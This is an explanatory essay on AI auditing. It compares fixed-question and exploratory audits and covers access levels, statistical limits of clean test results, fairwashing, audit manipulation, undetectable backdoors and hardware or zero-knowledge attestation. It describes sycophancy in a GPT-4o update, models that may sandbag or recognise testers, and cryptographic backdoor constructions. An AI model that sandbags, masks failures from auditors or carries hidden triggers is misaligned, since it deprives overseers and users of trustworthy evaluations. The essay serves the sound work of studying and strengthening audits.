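# Auditing AI with questions fixed in advance, compared with open-ended access

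## What fixed-question and exploratory audits are

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, to establish whether the system is safe, secure or fair enough for its use. The auditor usually comes from outside the company. Some developers invite auditors in before they release a model, a few laws require audits (New York City has one for hiring software), and researchers have proposed that rival states use audits to check each other's compliance with agreements on AI. In each case, somebody has to decide what the auditor may look at and whether the auditor may change plans after seeing something unexpected.

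In a fixed-question audit, a developer and an auditor might agree on a test of 500 questions about biological weapons and a score threshold. The auditor runs the test and reports only whether the model scored below the threshold. If the model's written reasoning reaches the right answer to question 212 but its final reply gives a wrong one, the auditor marks the reply wrong and moves on, because the agreement doesn't allow anything else. In an exploratory audit of the same model, the auditor could stop at question 212, reword it, try fifty similar questions, and ask the developer whether anything in training could have taught the model to give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly.

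In a fixed-question audit, such as the threshold test, the parties agree on every check and the form of its answer before the auditor sees any results. In an exploratory audit, the auditor chooses each step based on the results so far. Choosing a question after seeing earlier answers is called adaptive questioning. An audit's scope is the list of questions, dates, models and data that the agreement lets the auditor examine.

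Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for statistical testing in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They contrast tests with a sampling plan set in advance and adaptive tests, where the tester decides as results come in which cases to grade next and when to stop. They also point out that finding one failure mode proves a system is not robust, but passing a targeted set of tests does not certify that it is.

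OpenAI used both approaches in 2025 to test an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its account that May, OpenAI wrote that its prepared evaluations had generally looked good, as had its A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions. Some expert testers had reported after hands-on use that the model felt slightly off. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. The testers had not identified the problem either, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so exploration gave OpenAI only a vague concern to weigh against good test results.

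### Kinds of access

How much of a system an auditor can see is a separate matter from whether the questions are fixed, and the vocabulary for it comes from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. White-box access adds the internals: the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the values the model computes as it processes an input) and the gradients (which show how a small change to the weights or the input would change the result). With fine-tuning access, the auditor can train the model further, for instance to bring out a hidden ability. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, logs, internal documents and staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is the source of that last term. It also places grey-box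 access between black and white, giving the auditor some internals, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, and reserve white-box for evaluators who can also change the formula that training minimises. Their black-box level can include the model's raw reasoning, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn off the safety filters. It also covers auditors who have only an ordinary customer account.

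*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs. Such access provides evidence about the exact system being audited, works with any system design, and makes queries easy to repeat. The paper also claims that the results necessarily match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the model responds to auditors as it does to other users.

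### Depth of access and freedom to explore

Deep access and freedom to explore are easy to confuse, but each can come without the other. (An API, in the table, is an interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. Red-teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.)

| | Steps fixed in advance | Next step depends on findings |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | An agreed benchmark run through an API, with one score as the result | Red-teaming through the same API, with whatever prompts look promising |
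| White-box access | An agreed probe run on the model's activations, with one number as the result | An auditor who traces a strange answer to the activations behind it, then fine-tunes the model to test the explanation |

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property off a model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than many transcripts would be. An audit agreement could fix that probe and a pass mark in advance. The auditor would then examine the model's internals but learn about only one property.

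Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, described an arrangement in which an outside researcher uploads a tool that automates an analysis of the model's internals, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. This is a fixed-question audit if the researcher gets only one upload. If she can read the results and send a modified tool, she is exploring, even though she has no more access to the model than before. Casper and colleagues discuss a variant in which auditors experiment freely with a mock model and mock data, build their tests there, and submit them to run on the real ones. Most of the exploring then happens on the mock, so auditors can miss an oddity peculiar to the real model.

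Audits of material outside the model can also be fixed-question or exploratory. Charnock and colleagues list yes/no attestations as a minimal form of disclosure. OpenAI gave one to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An auditor who can read the internal reports and then question the people who wrote them can learn much more.

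### Three features of a fixed question

In the biological weapons test, the question is fixed in advance, the developer knows it, and the answer is narrow (above or below a threshold). These features often occur together, but they cause different problems, and an audit can have some without the others.

In a secret held-out test, the auditor writes a fixed, narrow set of questions in advance and reports a score. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for this sort of protection in audits of leading AI companies. Companies would commit not to view, keep or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent, and auditors would consider adding marked "canary" data to their test sets so that they could later detect whether a model had trained on them. Even if the questions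 are secret, a developer could still notice that a test is under way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, observe that a dishonest party might recognise testers by their prompts or internet addresses, though they think this may be hard. Secrecy also doesn't help an auditor follow up on an odd answer, because the questions are fixed.

Fixed questions can allow broad answers, as when a published questionnaire asks for essays and documents. An auditor can also choose questions freely but receive only narrow answers, as in the game of twenty questions, where the player picks each question after hearing the last yes or no. Shevlane compares a narrow answer to the signal of a sniffer dog, which shows that a bag holds explosives and reveals nothing else in it. A party worried about its secrets might therefore get much of the protection it wants by restricting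 only the answers, leaving the auditor free to choose the questions. This protection weakens as the auditor asks more questions, because enough yes-or-no answers together reveal a good deal of information.

### Why developers and rival states prefer fixed questions

Developers worry mainly about leaks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a British defence think tank with support from Google, lists leaked intellectual property, reverse engineering, theft of the model, and criminals or state-backed spies who exploit an auditor's access. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see the probabilities behind a model's outputs may be able to work out parts of its architecture, and that evaluators who serve several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues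 argue that if the model stays on the developer's servers and contracts bind the auditor, the risk falls to about the level of existing practices. They add that a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire, may be a likelier source of leaks.

Privacy is another reason, since training data and usage logs can contain personal information that the law protects. Open-ended audits also take staff time and can delay a release.

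Fixed questions also make audits easier to compare, which matters to outsiders as much as to developers. If every auditor uses the same method, readers can compare one company's result with another's. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration because an auditor who writes down the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results cannot reinterpret them afterwards. An exploratory audit gives up some of these advantages. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tester who looks for hard cases cannot use them to estimate how well the system does on average.

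The pressure to restrict inspectors is even stronger between rival states. A government that limits its own AI work will want proof that others do the same, but no government wants to open its models, data and code to an adversary. Baker and colleagues note that in past agreements it was politically crucial for verification not to leak information that would create serious security risks. They look for rules that can be reduced to measurable properties, such as whether a model's training used fewer than X operations or whether the model scores below Y on a specific risk evaluation. They acknowledge that even a perfectly verified score does not settle whether the rule deals with the danger that prompted it.

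Auditors and those who study them complain that audits allow too little time, too little freedom to widen the scope, and too little access to staff. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run failed tests. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats twenty business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Brundage and colleagues warn that important issues may emerge only midway through an audit, and that a narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI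 companies. Chiodo says a million documents are useless without staff to explain them: "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

Many of the people who say this would gain from wider access, and developers gain from narrower access. What either group says is good evidence of what it wants but weaker evidence of which failures go undetected.

### A short history of structured access

The argument about auditors' access grew out of an older one about whether developers should publish their models at all. In 2022 Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to a middle course in which the developer keeps the model, typically on its own servers, and lets users interact with it in controlled ways. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting around them by modifying or copying the model. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through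 an API. Shevlane wrote mostly about users who might do harm, but also mentioned that the same interface could support safety research by outsiders.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to work out what "minimally sufficient access" would be for outside researchers. They divided access into sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and background information about the model, then surveyed published research and interviewed researchers. Some researchers had dropped projects because their access was limited, and others could not explain behaviour they observed because they knew too little about how the developer had built the model. Many evaluations at the time needed only sampling, though the researchers thought it important to move beyond tests of behaviour. Looking for a sufficient minimum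 favours fixed questions, since one can only work out the minimum for a task specified in advance.

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues drew up their levels of access partly to clarify what it means.

### Five kinds of failure

AI failures differ in what hides them from an auditor. Visible failures are the easiest to find. These are failures that someone has thought to ask about and that show up in ordinary outputs. For example, a decent test set will catch a chatbot that gives false answers to plain medical questions.

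A triggered failure appears only on rare or specific inputs. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour deliberately trained into a model that appears only when, for example, the prompt contains a particular phrase. Auditors can't try every possible input, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. They also describe attack prompts, built with the help of gradients, that look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would be very unlikely to come up with one.

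A masked failure is one that the model or its developer hides on recognising a test. For example, a model might sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can, on a test of dangerous abilities. To do this it needs evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. There is some evidence that models have a related ability, recognising who is asking. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when that person appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, and answering a lab employee cautiously is not the same as hiding a failure. But older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says this is no longer visible in newer ones.

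Substitution means that the system the auditor tested is not the system in use. A dishonest developer could submit a safer model for testing, but substitution can also happen without cheating. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change a good deal during a twenty-day evaluation, so customers get a different version from the one the auditor saw. The kinds of failure can also overlap. If a developer plants a backdoor and switches it off for inspectors, the failure is both triggered and masked.

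The last kind is the unnamed failure, which nobody has yet thought to ask about. GPT-4o's sycophancy nearly qualifies, but OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and lacked only a test for it, which the company then added. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a forum post on the episode, asks about any other failure for which nobody has written a specific test. Clear examples of unnamed failures can be found only in hindsight, because anyone who can describe one beforehand can add it to the list of questions.

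## What theory says a fixed set of questions can detect

A test can miss a rare failure even when that failure is on the list of things to test for. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and an auditor tries n inputs chosen independently. All n miss the failure with probability (1 − p)^n, so the auditor sees it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the model fails on one input in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions catches the failure about 9.5% of the time. The auditor needs about 30,000 questions to catch it 95% of the time.

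### What a clean result proves

The same formula can be solved for the failure rate to interpret a clean result. If n trials turn up no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, because at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this bound to statistical work of 1934. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 1% and 0.1% respectively, at 95% confidence. Each tenfold reduction in the bound therefore requires about ten times as many trials.

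A 500-question test with no failures puts the failure rate below about 0.6%. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests could fail six million times. Engineers typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would take three billion trials without a failure.

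The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the inputs the system meets in use. Five hundred rewordings of one question may amount to little more than one trial. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. Suppose an unsafe model fails harmfully on one test input in 10,000 but on half of the inputs in real use. The paper shows that if a safe model and this unsafe one are equally likely beforehand, any estimate of the harm rate based on 1,000 test answers will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average.

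Readers of an audit report also need to know what the auditor counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at how developers report zero or near-zero results. One OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, where the model had 30 attempts at each. Neither converts directly into a number of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a count may be rounded, so it doesn't establish that nobody saw a failure.

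An auditor can learn more from a fixed list of questions by recording more than pass or fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if harm is rare enough, a clean result from a given number of independent trials is not informative evidence of safety. But the rate depends on what counts as harm. A judge who also flags borderline answers will see more events, so the same number of trials may be enough to be informative. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a bad behaviour, even if it didn't do so this time. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries. This let them forecast failures across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested, though the tester still has to choose which behaviour to measure.

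### When choosing the next question helps

Adaptive questioning helps most when each answer shows where to look next. For example, a company's files might be arranged as a binary tree, with one document at the top and ten levels below it. Each document above the bottom level indicates which of the two beneath it to read next, and the last document on this trail contains the answer. An auditor who can follow the trail reads only 11 documents, but one who must list her requests in advance has to ask for all 2,047 to be sure of getting the answer, because any document she leaves out might be on the trail. If she asks only for the top document and everything in its left branch, 1,024 documents in all, she has a one-half chance of getting the answer, assuming the trail is equally likely to go left or right.

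Something similar happens with a lender that approves everyone above some cut-off income. If there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, an adaptive auditor can find the right one with ten made-up applicants by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. A fixed list needs 1,023 applicants to be sure of finding it. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) use this kind of search to estimate how much more often a model approves one group than another. The model computes a weighted score from d features, and the applicants' features follow bell curves. Random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε² questions for an error of ε, or about 10,000 for an error of one percentage point. The adaptive search needs a number roughly proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors, so it needs far fewer questions when the model has few features and the auditor wants a precise estimate. Yan and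 Zhang also prove that no method can need far fewer questions than the better of these two.

However, adaptive questioning doesn't always help. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 items is faulty, and the auditor can ask whether any group of items contains the fault. She numbers the items from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. For each digit, she asks whether the fault is among the items with a 1 in that place. The ten answers give the faulty item's binary number. She can write all ten questions in advance, and even an adaptive auditor can't guarantee finding the fault with fewer, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 possibilities.

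This works only because she knows there is exactly one fault. If items 1 and 2 are both faulty, the answers are the same as for a single fault in item 3, so the auditor with the fixed list wrongly reports item 3. An adaptive auditor would check item 3, find nothing wrong, and realise that her assumption of a single fault was wrong.

Exploration also doesn't help if the failures are scattered at random. Srivastava considers a model with triggers hidden so that every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, regardless of earlier answers. An adaptive auditor with m queries then finds a trigger with probability at most mε. For 1,000 queries and one trigger per 10,000 inputs, that is at most 10%, barely above the 9.5% from blind sampling. A secret phrase that activates a backdoor could behave this way if similar phrases have no effect. Many real failures probably do leave some trail, such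 as a half-wrong answer or an odd piece of reasoning, but we can't determine how many by mathematics alone. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the most important open question about its results is how well adaptive methods scale for rare harms.

Looking inside the model can help even when triggers are scattered. Srivastava proves that if a probe detects the triggered state well enough, an auditor can estimate the harm rate in use with a number of samples that doesn't grow as triggers become rarer in tests. But somebody has to know what the probe should look for, and the proof assumes the auditor can also sample inputs from real use, access that would help a black-box auditor too.

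### When the audited party knows the questions

The discussion so far has assumed that the system answers the auditor as it would answer anyone else, but a company that knows what the auditor will ask can prepare. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases where outsiders may not have seen what users saw, including a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Most of the theory concerns fairness audits of models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. These models are much simpler than chatbots, which makes proofs possible.

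One fixed question a regulator might ask is "What rule do you use?" Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fairwashing* how a company could give a misleading answer. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. Their program, LaundryML, searches for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce most of an unfair model's decisions while treating two groups more equally. They tested it on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The best rule list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points, so an auditor who saw only the list would see less than half of the model's gap.

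Explanations of single decisions were even easier to fake. For each of the 2,634 women in the census data whose rejections they examined, the program found a rule that gave the same rejection and showed no unfairness among similar people. On a second dataset, about reoffending, the best general rule list matched the model on only 74.8% of people. An auditor who can compare the list with many real decisions would notice such mismatches, but the mismatches wouldn't prove bad faith, because any simplified explanation is wrong about some cases. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that fairwashed explanations also work for people outside the group they were built for, which makes them harder to detect.

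*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a single explanation can never expose a lying provider. It compares the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The provider makes a discriminatory decision, then invents a lawful rule that gives the same result for that person and presents that rule as its explanation. Such rules are easy to find because half of all possible lawful yes-or-no rules agree with any given decision.

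Two answers can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer says he turned someone away because of their shoes, but lets in someone else with the same shoes, the shoes weren't the reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people who match on every lawful feature but get different decisions an incoherent pair, and prove that every discriminatory model has at least one. To test how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of bank customers, then swapped four of the customers' features, which were employment, sex and marital status (a single combined feature), age, and status as foreigners. Swapping all four changed the decision 4.25% of the time, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. By the sampling formula, an auditor needs about 110 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second for a 99% chance of finding an incoherent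 one. (The paper's own figures, 160 and 2,555, fit 99.9% confidence rather than the stated 99%.) A fixed list of pairs would work as long as the provider doesn't recognise them and make its answers match.

Yan and Zhang consider a company that answers truthfully during an audit and then replaces its model. They assume the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, and that the new model must give the same answers to the audit questions, because the auditor could ask them again. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to under those conditions.

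This guarantee can require far more questions than an accurate estimate does. In an example adapted from the paper, a model rejects all 1,000 members of a group, and the auditor wants to know the approval rate to within 25 percentage points. Asking about roughly 24 people chosen at random is enough for 90% confidence. But the company could then start approving everyone the auditor didn't ask about, so a manipulation-proof audit must cover at least half the group. Without randomness, even an adaptive auditor has to ask about roughly half the group just to estimate the current model's approval rate.

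*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rule about repeating answers but lets the company use a model flexible enough to fit any set of decisions. Its "No need to aim" theorem proves that no audit strategy, adaptive or fixed, then protects better than random sampling. The answer about one applicant gives no information about any other, so only the number of people tested in each group matters. If the auditor has tested 10% of each group, the company can still choose among models whose gaps in approval rates differ by as much as 1.8, out of a possible 2.

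Experiments on three datasets fit the theorem. Among linear models, simple neural networks and decision trees, those that could fit arbitrary data more closely left more room for manipulation. This counts against adaptive questioning only if the company can change everything except the audited answers and the audit then ends. An auditor who comes back later with new questions could catch the change.

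**Giving the auditor different answers.** *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) models a company that recognises the auditor's questions, receives them all at once, and answers them differently from the same questions asked by users. The auditor's defence is prior knowledge, meaning some idea of what honest answers would look like. The first result is that this knowledge doesn't help if it is public, because a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can pick a set that is both plausible and fair. Such a set must exist, because otherwise the auditor could conclude that the company was unfair without asking anything.

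An auditor's private knowledge helps to some extent. Suppose the auditor of a content filter has secretly collected posts and established which ones the filter should let through. To look fair, the company has to change some of its answers, and the auditor will see that some of the changed answers on these posts are wrong. If there are too many mistakes, the auditor concludes that the company is cheating. The chance of catching it depends on how many mistakes the auditor tolerates and how unequally the correct answers treat the two groups. If the correct answers treat both groups equally, this method can never detect the manipulation. The auditor must also allow for honest errors, which makes some manipulation hard to distinguish from ordinary mistakes. In the researchers' tests, the company could often conceal gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers note that sending questions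 one at a time would make cheating harder and let the auditor use early answers to choose later questions.

A company can also cheat in choosing the test data or the model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that a company allowed to pick the audit sample can build one that looks representative and passes, even when the full dataset fails. Larger samples make this harder. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that trains many models, picks the one that suits its interests, and doesn't disclose the others. Neither black-box tests nor retraining the model from the same code and data would reveal this, because nobody has altered anything. The paper suggests requiring developers to register their plans in advance, then auditing the code and data against those plans. An auditor could therefore want the developer to fix its choices beforehand, even if her own questions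 stay open.

### Backdoors that exploration cannot find

Cryptography sets a harder limit, which applies even to an auditor who can ask any question. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an imagined case in which a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount requested. It could then sell this service to applicants.

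Their black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign messages, and anyone can check a signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The company adds a signature checker to the model that treats part of every application as a possible signature. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid one, so the model behaves exactly as it would have without the backdoor. When an application does contain a valid signature, the checker sets the decision.

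The proof covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, no auditor with feasible computing power can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, however she adapts her questions. Reading the model's code doesn't help her find such an input either. But she might see the signature checker in the code, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, and that would be reason enough to reject the model. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor, because they also show how to build a network that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged.

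The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. It covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who has all the weights and training data still can't tell, in any feasible time, whether the model has a backdoor. For networks built on random Fourier features (random waves added together), the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption. For the other kind, random ReLU networks, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a small hidden pattern in random data.

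Neither kind of network is much like a modern language model, in which training adjusts all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the white-box backdoors could survive further training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended white-box undetectability to language models, but only for a training process that ends by scrambling the model's code, and only under a stronger cryptographic assumption.

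All of these results apply to an attacker who plants a backdoor on purpose and controls more than the labels on the training data. An attacker with less control loses the advantage. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only put false labels on training examples. The backdoor then works only if the model learns from those examples which inputs are triggers. An auditor with white-box access and as many labelled examples could run the same training process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for her to learn, it was also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work.

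Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the auditor first needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. Kaneko expects them to come from red-teaming or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test creates a similar problem without any cryptography. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system adapts to the test setting, no finite set of behavioural tests can establish what it would do elsewhere. Testing every case is rarely possible. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that an auditor who treats an AI agent as a black box needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with one of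 the limits on the agent's size. With fewer observations, the auditor will always be unable to distinguish some safe agent from some unsafe one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) suggests that auditors could make finer distinctions among the behaviours they see, or add a source of information that the system doesn't control.

Records of how a developer trained a model could be such a source. The white-box backdoor depends on rigged random numbers, so Goldwasser and colleagues propose that the client supply the random numbers and require proof that the developer trained the model with them. A fixed check, agreed before training starts, would then rule out a backdoor that no amount of exploring the finished model could reveal. Producing this proof would take the developer considerably more computation than the training alone. The client would also have to specify the training procedure in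 advance, which is difficult for a bank that hires outside experts to design its model.

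## Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs of a fixed check

An auditor without a copy of the model usually has to trust the developer's claim that a test ran properly, on the right model, and gave the reported score. Hardware or cryptography can replace that trust, but only if the parties first write the check as a program. Both methods therefore suit fixed-question audits much better than exploratory ones.

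### How an attested audit runs

The hardware method uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents private even from the machine's owner. The chip also produces a signed record of which software runs, called an attestation, which an outsider can check (MIRI, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure for running a whole benchmark this way.

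1. The parties agree on a program to manage the audit, which anyone can read. The auditor settles the test questions and scoring code with a regulator and doesn't show them to the developer.
2. The managing program starts inside an enclave, the sealed area of the machine. The chip measures the program by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the program. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs the fingerprint together with the public key.
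3. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on. If it matches, the developer encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test. Only the enclave holds the private key that opens them.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the managing program. It produces one overall result.
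5. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log and shuts down.

The auditor gets a score without seeing the weights or the model's answers, and the questions stay hidden from the developer. If the score puzzles the auditor, she can't read the transcripts to find out why unless the parties agree on a new program that releases them.

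Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in Amazon's cloud with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights. They compressed the weights to four bits each so the model would fit in the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), XSum (news articles to summarise) and ToxicChat (user messages, some of which try to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and a 16-bit version on a graphics chip (GPU). The tokens in the table are the word fragments that language models read and write.

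| | Enclave | Same cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Running the model in the enclave reduced its speed by only about 10%, but more than doubled the price because the enclave needed a larger machine. Most of the slowdown relative to GPU inference came from using an ordinary processor. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure fits the processor without an enclave. A test with 500 replies of 1,000 tokens each would still be affordable, at about $29, and would take three days.

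Size is a harder limit, because a leading model wouldn't fit in such an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with built-in TEEs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but noted in 2025 that the technology couldn't split a model across several GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that companies train and run the most advanced models on many GPUs, so an attestation from one chip might not give auditors enough information.

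Compression creates another problem because the attested score belongs to the compressed model. In an optional step, an enclave compresses the full model and attests to having done so, so that users can accept the score as an approximation of the full model's score. In the prototype, the approximation would have been close for toxicity but less close for MMLU, where the two versions scored 7.5 points apart, though they also differed in how much text they could take in.

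*Cove*, a framework presented at the ICML conference in 2026, is meant for audits involving several developers, auditors and regulators, each with secrets to keep from the others. Earlier researchers wrote a custom protocol for each kind of audit, and had to establish trust again for every new combination of parties and secrets. Cove provides reusable attested steps that parties can chain together. For example, one enclave could attest to a model's score on a secret benchmark, and another could then serve users only if the model it loaded had that score. The framework can also express two-sided checks of capability, which might suit rivals. The working demonstration, on Intel's version of a TEE, covers only the secret benchmark.

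Lawfare reports a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran agreed code on private data from several of them. All the parties could inspect the code before it ran.

### Objections to trusted hardware

The most basic objection to a TEE is that its users have to trust its maker. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that an attestation depends on the chip vendor's signing keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both supplied the enclave technology and ran the cloud. A government that regards the United States as an adversary might well refuse to rely on Amazon's signature.

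Schnabl and colleagues reply that the parties can run the same audit on TEEs from several makers, and each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but leaks more likely, because one broken TEE is enough to expose the model and the test. If there are three kinds of TEE, each with an independent 10% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker could forge all three attestations is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one TEE leaks is 27%.

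Researchers have broken TEEs several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks from 2021, 2024 and 2025, which used patterns in encrypted memory, malicious interrupts, and false information given to the processor about its memory. An attestation identifies the firmware, so the usual response is for users to reject attestations from versions with known flaws. This protects later audits, but it can't recover weights that have already leaked.

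Physical attacks matter most when the audited company or state owns the machine. Schnabl and colleagues argue that memory encryption keeps out an attacker with physical access. But NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee for the H100 chip, according to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The parties could keep the machine somewhere that neither can enter alone, but they would then have to trust the guards.

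### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can do much the same job as hardware attestation without special chips. It proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. For example, it could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint answers at least 400 of 500 questions correctly.

The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a fingerprint that hides them but no other set of weights will match. The auditor then supplies the questions, the correct answers and a pass mark. As *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes, the developer's program checks that the weights match the commitment, runs the model on the questions, scores the answers and compares the score with the pass mark. It expresses all these steps as equations and produces a proof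 that the equations hold. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights.

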